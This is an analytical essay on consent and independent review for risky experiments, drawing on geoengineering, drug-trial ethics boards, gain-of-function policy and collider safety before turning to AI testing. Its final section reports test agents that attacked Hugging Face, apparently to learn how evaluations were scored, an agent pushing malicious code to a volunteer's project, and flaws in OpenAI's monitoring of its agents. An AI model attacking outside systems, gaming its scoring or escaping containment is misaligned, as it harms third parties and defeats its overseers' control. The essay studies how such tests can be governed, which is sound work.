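Harvard's SCoPEx project was a plan to study one way of cooling the planet. Researchers wanted to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up, release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust, and measure how it spread and reacted. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing anything.

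In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents organisations of the Indigenous Saami people in Finland, Norway, Russia and Sweden, wrote to the project's advisory committee together with Swedish environmental groups. They argued that the technology was too dangerous to develop, and objected that nobody had consulted the Saami or the Swedish public. The council had no legal power over the flight. But the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew, and at the end of March the committee recommended suspending the flight until the project had consulted people in Sweden. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without flying the balloon.

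In Alameda, California, local representatives had the power to stop an experiment. In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying fine sea-salt particles from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum. They were studying how the particles behave in the air, as a step towards making clouds over the ocean reflect more sunlight. City officials said they had learned of the experiment from the press. In May the city told the researchers to stop because the work breached the museum's lease. Consultants hired by the city found no significant health risk to people nearby, but in June the city council voted unanimously against letting the spraying resume.

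The council was elected, acted in public and could refuse. However, it could intervene only because the ship was at a city pier, and it would have had no authority over a ship anchored further out. It also represented only Alameda, whose residents faced very little risk from the salt and would have received a tiny share of any climate benefit.

### Boundaries, timing and vetoes

In the Keys, the result depended on which residents were counted. Key Haven cast 643 votes and the county more than 40,000, so a combined count would have given little weight to the people who were to live among the mosquitoes. But other residents might catch dengue too, and a count of Key Haven alone would have ignored them. The board accepted the county's approval and moved the trial, which fits van de Poel's concern for minorities fairly well, provided that the next neighbourhood agrees.

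The effects of some experiments have no natural geographic boundary. A gene drive, for example, is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population over generations. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* notes that most Africans arguably have a stake in the first trial, wherever it begins, because the change could in theory spread across large regions of Africa. It recommends involving regional and multinational bodies with authority to represent people across borders. An AI agent on the open internet can also affect people in many countries, and can do so within seconds.

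Late notice caused trouble in all three places. Oxitec held webinars about its new mosquito only after the EPA had approved it. Harvard had chosen a launch site and a date before talking to the Saami, and Alameda's officials heard about the spraying after it had started. By that stage the experimenter has spent money, and the community can do little except accept or protest. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, describes a Texas council hearing that ran late into the night in a nearly empty room. A speaker asked whether there would be a chance to weigh in, and when the mayor told her she was doing so, the speaker asked whether weighing in came with any power.

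The developers of 2026 did not get even that far, since the people exposed to their tests learned about them afterwards.

A community with real power to refuse an experiment can block knowledge that would benefit people everywhere. The SCoPEx equipment test posed almost no physical danger to northern Sweden. Its opponents mainly worried about where the research might lead, and it is hard to see why the people near one launch site should decide that for the world. The opponents' defenders can answer that no global body had offered anyone a vote, so a local objection was the only kind that could have any effect.

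Local vetoes can also bring back the unilateralist's curse if an experimenter who is refused can move to a more permissive place, because one community's approval is then enough for the experiment to go ahead. If every community has to agree, the problem is reversed, and a single refusal can block the experiment. Local vetoes therefore work best for harms that stay local, such as noise or pollution near a test site, and work badly for research into changing the climate and for tests on the open internet.

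### Who could speak for everyone with a website?

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* argues that everyone should have a part in governing AI because everyone will feel its effects. It proposes adapting more participatory forms of regulation, many of them local, but acknowledges that AI is close to the opposite of a local issue. Live-internet evaluations raise the same difficulty because website owners live in every country and include banks, police forces, volunteer programmers and people with personal pages, and no organisation represents them all.

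A citizens' assembly could represent the people who share the risk. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot so that the group resembles the population, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask for recommendations. Belgium did this for AI in early 2024, when 60 residents met over three weekends during its presidency of the EU Council. In 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched a forum with several technology companies, including Meta and Cohere, on how AI agents should behave.

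Choosing participants by lot avoids the main fault of the EPA's comment process, in which only motivated people took part. But both exercises were advisory, and neither was a vote on whether developers may run tests that endanger outsiders. An assembly would be too slow to approve individual tests, but it could answer general questions, such as whether a developer may ever give a model internet access with its safeguards off, and on what terms. A developer or government would have to promise beforehand to follow the answer, or at least to explain publicly why it had not.

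Elected governments can make binding decisions, and voters can remove them. They best fit van de Poel's requirement of democratic legitimacy, but each represents only its own country. Australia's government could permit tests on its own agencies' servers but could not consent for Hugging Face, and neither the British nor the American government could consent for a programmer in Brazil. Governments may also have an interest in the experiment. AISI, whose agents tried to get malicious code into a volunteer's project, is part of the British government, so that government could hardly have represented the volunteer impartially.

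Bodies from the affected sector would know more and could act faster. Hosting companies, the foundations that support open-source software and national computer emergency teams already deal with attacks, and some have staff on duty around the clock. They could tell a developer which systems are too fragile to touch and demand a halt when something goes wrong. But large companies would probably dominate these bodies, and a hosting company may accept a risk that falls mostly on its customers. Because nobody elected these bodies, they should not decide whether the public must bear a new kind of risk.

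The best arrangement would probably have legislatures decide which kinds of test are acceptable, with an assembly's advice where the public is divided, and give sector bodies advance notice and the power to stop a test that threatens their members. The people exposed would then have a say in the rules and someone who could act for them, although not every website owner would have consented.

A developer can also shrink the community that shares the risk by limiting a model to sites whose owners have agreed. The model might still get past those limits. A legislature or an assembly could sensibly accept or refuse that risk only if someone other than the developer had first checked how large it was.

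## Independent review in medicine, biology and physics

Someone has to judge how dangerous an experiment is, and the people running it have reasons to get the answer wrong. Independent review gives that judgement to others. Medicine, biology and physics have all tried it, but "review" there can mean anything from a board that can forbid a drug trial to a panel that can only write a report. How well a review protects people depends mostly on six features:

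- who appoints the reviewers, and who pays them
- what triggers a review, and who decides whether an experiment qualifies
- what test the experiment has to pass
- whether the reviewers can refuse it
- how much the public can see of the reviewers, their evidence and their reasons
- whether the reviewers can stop work already under way

### Ethics boards and monitoring committees

Before testing a new drug or medical device on people in the United States, researchers need approval from an institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics board. Kutz (2009) described the rules to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a federal watchdog. A board must have at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and none may have a conflict of interest. It may approve a study only if the researchers have minimised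 the risks to participants, the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and knowledge the study is likely to produce, and the researchers will seek consent and protect private data. The board can require changes or reject the study, and it must review any study it approves at least once a year.

A board can also suspend a study that is going badly. Boards have considerable formal power, but they also have weaknesses. A university usually appoints its own board, and a company without one can pay a commercial board to review its studies. Boards generally deliberate in private. Their test also covers only participants, leaving out the bystanders whom SACHRP wanted boards to consider.

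A yearly check is too slow if patients in a trial are dying. Many large trials therefore also have a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians from outside the trial. They see the results for each treatment as they come in, while the researchers treating the patients do not. In the 1980s, for example, doctors often gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable assumption that this would save lives. An American trial tested this, and in April 1989 its monitoring committee saw that about 8% of the patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 3% on a placebo. The committee recommended stopping both drugs, and the researchers did.

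A monitoring committee formally only advises the trial's sponsor, which usually appoints it and makes the final decision. But a sponsor that ignored its advice would have trouble defending itself in court. The committee is useful because it sees the results while there is still time to act. In July, OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days during a test. An annual review would not have helped, but outsiders watching the test's records might have noticed.

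Drug regulators have more power than either body. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company run experiments on a product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The FDA sees trial results at roughly the same time as the company. Companies also have a strong incentive to behave well, because much of their future profit depends on drugs that the same regulator has yet to approve. A commercial ethics board, by contrast, depends on the company for its next contract.

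Approval regulation relies on conditions that medicine meets. Medicine has identifiable products with identifiable makers, and a manageable list of things that could go wrong, such as liver damage, which toxicologists know how to look for. Carpenter thinks AI fits these conditions poorly.

### Reviewing genetic engineering in public

When biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, some worried about creating new diseases. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974. It issued safety guidelines in 1976, after scientists had called their own pause and held a conference at Asilomar. NIH appointed the committee's members, who came to include ethicists, lawyers and members of the public as well as scientists. The committee met in public and published its agenda beforehand.

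The most worrying types of experiment went to the national committee, and a local biosafety committee could handle many of the others. As biologists learned that most of the work was safer than they had feared, NIH moved more of it to the local committees or exempted it. This seems a sensible way to start with strict rules and still be able to relax them.

The committee advised the NIH director, who could withhold funding but had no authority over companies that took none, though many of them followed the guidelines voluntarily. In 1983 the committee backed the first planned release of genetically modified bacteria outdoors, which researchers wanted to spray on potato plants to protect them from frost. Campaigners sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the release because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. The researchers ran the trial in 1987. Public review had given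 opponents a chance to object before the spraying, which the residents of Alameda did not have.

Public review of a trial did not guarantee that researchers would report problems honestly. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in 1999 in a gene therapy trial that the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had reviewed. NIH then asked other researchers using the same type of virus about serious problems among their patients. They reported 691 problems, only 39 of which they had previously disclosed to NIH, though the rules required prompt reports.

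NIH ended the committee's case-by-case review of gene therapy in 2019, saying it duplicated the work of other regulators. It now wants to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy covering all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), institutions would have to publish the current membership of their local biosafety committees online, instead of sending NIH a list every year, so the public could at least find out who reviews experiments nearby. NIH has also drafted a standard form for the committees' minutes.

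### Research that could make pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to find out what nature might produce. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers chose to pause this work for a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily.

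The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the US health department introduced a review framework. NIH and other funders sent a proposal to a panel of government officials if they expected the research to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. The panel applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work equally well. These criteria are a good test and close to the duty to justify. But the panel met in secret and did not publish its members' names, and it reviewed only a handful of projects because the funders decided which ones qualified. The public learned from journalists in 2019 that the panel had cleared two bird flu projects.

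A broader policy followed in 2024. NIH announced in January 2025 how it would apply the policy, with separate oversight for research that could be misused and for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. The start date was 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of American research universities, and two scientific societies jointly complained that NIH had still not told institutions what paperwork it wanted.

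On 5 May, one day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the January plan and stopped new applications for such research. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were on hold in 2025. About half of them were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

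The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than 14 months. It bans federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on the possible consequences of the research.

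A single new review body will examine proposals that might fall under the ban. It must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The 2017 panel had no such requirements. The new body should normally answer within 90 days. Researchers who find that a project already under way may now fall under the ban must stop it immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. They can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report this.

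However, the review body can only make recommendations, and the agency considering the grant decides. Researchers also start the review process themselves by declaring in writing whether their project might qualify. The funding agency checks these declarations, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year. For projects that go to review, the researcher and the institution's own committee write the risk assessment together. An assessment written partly by the grant applicant is a poor substitute for an independent one, although the review body can ask for more information.

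The wording has drawn criticism both from people who want stricter oversight and from people who fear it will restrict useful research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told journalists that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, considers it an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather see money spent on safe facilities and training than risk banning research that detects and treats disease.

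The government gave itself until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body, and set two different deadlines, 120 and 180 days, for agencies to issue guidance. Neither the body nor NIH's guidance appears to have been announced by early December. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. In both 2014 and 2025, the government paused the research before designing the review, so harmless projects caught by the pause have had to wait for years or months.

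The policy leaves a larger gap in privately funded research. Laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and a working group will consider whether to propose laws to cover them. Like the Common Rule, a funding condition would not bind an AI developer that pays for its own tests.

### Colliders and the chance that the argument is wrong

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to switch on a new particle collider, newspapers asked whether it might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director appointed four physicists to assess the risk, and they concluded that the collider was safe. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned similar reviews of its Large Hadron Collider, completed in 2003 and 2008. Most members of the 2008 group worked at CERN. None of these panels could block or stop an experiment, but the laboratories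 published their reports.

One fear at Brookhaven was that collisions might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The physicists' main reassurance was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon and elsewhere for billions of years, and the Moon has survived. However, debris from a cosmic ray collision flies off at great speed, while debris from a collider may move slowly enough to do more damage. An influential analysis addressed this difference by estimating how much strange matter cosmic rays would create in deep space and what would happen when it ended up in stars. Based on how rarely stars explode, it calculated a risk below 2 in a billion for each year of running the collider.

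Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong, and that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is. Then:

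P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001

That is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. (In their example, Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both of the added numbers and get about 1 in a million.) Almost all of the risk comes from the chance of error, so a smaller calculated probability would hardly lower the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on CERN's safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. Even with a probability that low, the total would still be about 1 in 10 million if the other two numbers stayed the same.

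A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. The strange-matter analysis needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each would add up to about 3 in 1,000. Experts make serious mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

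Brookhaven's safety case had a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even if planets were regularly destroyed, anyone able to ask the question would be living on one that had survived. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier estimate. A flawed safety argument doesn't mean that the experiment is dangerous, but nobody could have known in advance that this one was safe. Tegmark, a cosmologist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, were both outside the laboratory's panel, which is a good reason to publish safety arguments in full.

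The hardest number to estimate is the risk of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody really knows it, so they ask how low it would have to be. Suppose society would tolerate a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, out of what was then a world population of 6.5 billion. Even if the chance of a flawed argument were only 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that being confident of so low a risk required an argument nobody had supplied, and that the safety report should not have been the final word.

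An obvious objection is that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to end the world, so *not* dropping it seems equally risky. The reply is fair, but it depends heavily on which mechanisms count as plausible. Physicists who think a collider disaster has no plausible mechanism either will not be persuaded by the formula.

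More calculation of the same kind does little to reduce the risk of error, but a separate argument can reduce it a lot. In its 2008 analysis, for example, CERN argued that any black holes its collider made should evaporate at once. If that was wrong, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that got trapped in the Earth. If that was wrong too, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. There would be reason to worry only if all three arguments failed. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team estimate the risk while a second team of devil's advocates tries to show that the danger is real.

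The same formula fits Anthropic's security tests fairly well. With the internet connection closed, the models could hardly have harmed an outside company, so P(X|A) was close to zero. Nearly all the risk came from the possibility that the connection was open, and a reviewer who accepted the developer's description of the sandbox would have missed that risk.

The reviews compare as follows:

| Review | Who appoints | Trigger | Test | Can refuse? | Open to the public? | Can stop work? |
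|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Institution, or a hired company | Research on people covered by federal rules | Risks to participants are low and reasonable | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| Trial monitoring committee | Usually the sponsor | Large or dangerous trial | Results so far show harm or clear benefit | No | No | Advises |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | NIH | Listed types of experiment | Risk to health and environment | Advised NIH | Yes | Advised NIH |
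| 2017 pathogen panel | Health department | Referral by the funder | Eight criteria, including no safer method | Advised funder | No | No |
| 2026 pathogen body | Federal funding agencies | Researcher's declaration or funder's check | Whether the ban applies | Advises funder | Names and yearly report | No, but researchers must halt |
| Collider panels | The laboratory | Public alarm | Whether any danger is credible | No | Published reports | No |

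### A fake study and a fake board

The GAO tested the American system of ethics boards in 2008 and 2009 by inventing a medical company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a surgical product for women. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that the investigators based the product on one the FDA had withdrawn from the market. They sent the same study plan to three commercial boards.

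According to Kutz, two boards asked for so much more information, including the results of the supposed animal tests, that the investigators gave up. A manager at one worried that the product would cause infections, and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, Coast IRB, asked for a consent form that a ten-year-old could read and then approved the study by seven votes to none. Its minutes described the product as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the product, and nobody at Coast checked this in the FDA's public database. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

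The investigators also set up a fake ethics board and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. Because the trial was privately funded and involved no product regulated by the FDA, the fake board could have approved it without registering with any federal agency. The health department also listed the fake board in its directory. The department had three employees to handle about 300 board registrations and 300 other applications a month.

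Coast said it was the victim of a fraud. CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* says the company discovered the deception and reported it to the authorities, but by the chief executive's own account in BioWorld, he began checking only after a congressional committee had asked for the file. According to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, the FDA found that Coast had broken several rules protecting participants, and the company soon closed.

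Three boards are too few to show how often review fails, and the GAO had picked boards with light paperwork. Two of them did their job, but a company needs only one approval, so they could not protect anyone from the third. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, since the most lenient board decides. The FDA considered requiring sponsors of ordinary trials to tell other boards about a refusal, as sponsors of emergency trials must. It dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that shopping for boards was not a big enough problem.

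Payment adds to the difficulty even when nobody lies. The trade magazine MM&M reports that Congress took an interest partly because a board with the power to stop an antibiotic trial had let it continue without examining reports of fraud.

### Delay, inconsistency and missing evidence

Even careful boards can reach inconsistent decisions and take up a lot of staff time. When researchers sought approval from 43 American veterans' hospitals for a single observational study, 31 boards required a full review, ten used a faster procedure, one exempted the study and one rejected it as too risky. The approval process took about 4,700 hours of staff time. Since 2020, federal rules have required most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single board, which removes the inconsistency but leaves no second board to catch a mistake.

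The psychiatrist Scott Alexander collected researchers' experiences on his blog after reviewing *From Oversight to Overkill*, Simon Whitney's book criticizing ethics boards. One clinical researcher wrote that university boards take at least twice as long as commercial ones, often six months or more instead of three. Researchers can leave a slow commercial board for a faster competitor. In a trial of a liver treatment, a site with an especially slow local board left patients' abnormal test results unread for months while the patients kept taking the drug. When the site reported this, the board acknowledged the report and did nothing more. The researcher concluded that the delay had created only an illusion of safety.

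These are anecdotes, and others in the same collection are more favorable to boards. A scientist who submits a project to a board about once a month had never had one refused or substantially changed, and suggested that this might be because the research team thinks about consent from the start. If so, some of boards' most useful influence on researchers comes before they submit a proposal. People paid small sums to complete online surveys also found boards useful. When a researcher unfairly refused to pay them, complaining to the researcher's ethics board often worked, because no one else had any power over the researcher.

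Neither side can settle the argument with figures. Whitney notes that no national database records how many abusive proposals boards have turned down, and he knows of no board that keeps count. Boards make these decisions in private, so nobody outside can check whether a board was right to stop a study it considered dangerous. Boards could start fixing this by publishing their refusals and the reasons for them, leaving out the researchers' names.

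## Independent review of AI developers' experiments

Hardly any AI experiment needs an outsider's approval before it starts. The EU's approval requirement for field trials does not cover hacking tests, and no American law requires approval for AI tests that developers fund themselves. More outsiders are examining AI models every month, but they usually look at models that are about to go on sale or at the records of tests that have already gone wrong.

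### Who can refuse

The large developers have written safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards required for each. Under the version OpenAI published in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. A committee of the board can delay a release. Google DeepMind set up a Responsibility and Safety Council that gives similar advice on whether to continue developing or releasing a model. These committees know a lot and can see nearly everything, but they belong to the company that is waiting to release the product.

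They also rely on tests for evidence, including the one that reached Hugging Face, so they are unlikely to criticize the testing. A framework like this creates demand for risky experiments and does little to check how staff run them.

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page voluntary agreement at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, beginning with monitoring inside the company and an internal team that checks the monitoring works. President Trump called the approach "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on deadlines in December. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and an independent committee of its board should meet by the end of January 2027 to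 review whether the company is keeping to the agreement. The auditor's announced job is to monitor model safety, and the White House did not mention any power to stop a test.

The main government testers are Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar agreements. An executive order in June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access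 to frontier models*.

Neither institute has the formal power to refuse anything, but in practice the American government may have more say than the order suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would require approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

Government testing can find flaws a developer has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI found two new flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

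A tester that is independent of the developer can still run a dangerous test. AISI had no models to sell, but its July test led an agent to target a volunteer's software project. AISI was the experimenter in that case, and nobody was reviewing its work.

### Reviewing the model and reviewing the test

Pre-release review assesses whether a model is safe to sell, but someone also needs to review separately whether the tests are safe to run. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, so even a perfect system of pre-release review would not have covered it.

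Even for models that go on sale, review can come too late. A reviewer who examines the results of a hacking test does so after the hacking has happened. The June order gives the government 30 days before release, but by then the developer has probably been testing the model for weeks or months.

There are a few signs that people are reviewing tests. Kelly's *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs, Then Wrote Rules* describes the security rules that Anthropic published on 31 August for the outside firms that evaluate its models. The Next Web reports that these firms now have to meet requirements before they run an unreleased model without its safeguards. This is a review of an experiment before it begins, and it covers the kind of firm whose environments failed at three companies. But Anthropic wrote the rules and presumably decides who has met them, so nobody reviews Anthropic itself.

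BTW Media found a common defect behind Anthropic's July cases. A task could reach the outside world without any independent system deciding whether the destination and the action were authorised. Software can do part of that job, since it can block an address in a fraction of a second, but a person has to decide which addresses to block, preferably someone who doesn't need the test to go ahead.

### The investigations at OpenAI

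After the summer's incidents, both companies turned to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI also brought in Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms of the Hugging Face investigation in unusual detail. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned on two days, starting on the evening of 29 July, but invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. This was too much to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable.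 They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, for the work.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. The investigators had seven questions to answer about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators also could not run the prototype that had caused most of the damage, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

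OpenAI and the investigators agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

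The work was worth doing because its findings can help people design the next test. For example, it found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises were scored, rather than to steal the answers, so hiding the answer key better would not have removed their motive.

The review's independence is harder to defend. METR depends on good relations with companies, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time. In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues write that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and I see no reason to doubt them, but air-crash investigators do not need an airline to invite them back. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates airline crashes by law and chooses its own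 questions.

Over much the same weeks, OpenAI also had the two nonprofits conduct a pilot review of the system it uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices it lent them stayed in the building. The public received a broad summary of their 61-page report to OpenAI. This time the researchers could not independently disclose what the company had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

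### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September that it had engaged METR to investigate its own incidents. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended if both agreed. METR was to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, and employees could share confidential information with it. That is a better starting point than OpenAI's fixed dates, since an investigator who can look outside the known period may find a case the company missed. Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth incident, from January, because it skipped the set of test sessions that included it.

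In October the arrangement became much broader. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can demand removals in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

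Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though some material may be removed, and they can challenge those removals.

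These terms were hard to secure. Only days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks of trade secrets, both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

The difference shows in a review that METR published on 20 October, five days after the announcement but under an older agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change while it checked the draft. Still, both pieces of work appear under METR's name, and a reader who sees "reviewed by METR" cannot tell whether the reviewers read one document or spent months inside the company. Each published result needs to state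 the terms of the review.

None of this work involves approving experiments in advance. METR's staff at Anthropic may well hear about a test before it starts, and colleagues would probably listen if they objected. But the announced terms cover what METR can see and publish, and give it no power to block a test.

### What people have proposed

The most direct way to borrow from medicine would be to set up an ethics board for AI experiments. But companies' experience with ethics boards has been discouraging. Google closed an outside advisory council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, when people objected to some of its members. Nine of the 11 members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced a Taser-carrying drone for schools without consulting them. A board can have real power if the company grants it that power in advance. Meta,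 for example, set up a separately funded Oversight Board whose decisions on individual posts bind the company.

A board shared by several developers would be better than one each, since separate boards bring back the problem of the most lenient reviewer. It would need to count risks to outsiders, which medical boards mostly don't. (Some researchers have suggested a review board to protect the AI models themselves, in case they can be harmed. That is a different job.)

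Biology's containment levels are one precedent for deciding which tests need review. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, from an ordinary bench to sealed rooms and air-supplied suits, depending on the organism and the planned work. Anthropic borrowed the idea in 2023 for its AI Safety Levels, but those mainly set protections against theft of the model and misuse by customers. Levels for tests would depend on what the model can do, whether its refusals are off and what it can access. A chemistry quiz for a model with no tools would need no review. Testing a hacking agent in a closed network would require an independent check that the network was closed, and each test with open internet access would need approval.

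Containment levels would speed up review, because most tests would fall under a standing rule. But a biologist usually knows which virus they are handling, whereas a developer runs the test to find out what the model can do, and so would have to choose a level before knowing the model's capabilities. The sensible rule is to contain a new model as if it were somewhat more capable than expected, then relax the containment once the results are in. Under such a system, AISI would at least have had to reconsider a judgement it had made about weaker models.

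Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors with deep access to private information to check developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions, and could cover how it runs tests. Four "assurance levels" describe how far a reader can trust an audit. The first is roughly the best current practice. The second, the near-term goal for the leading developers, relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

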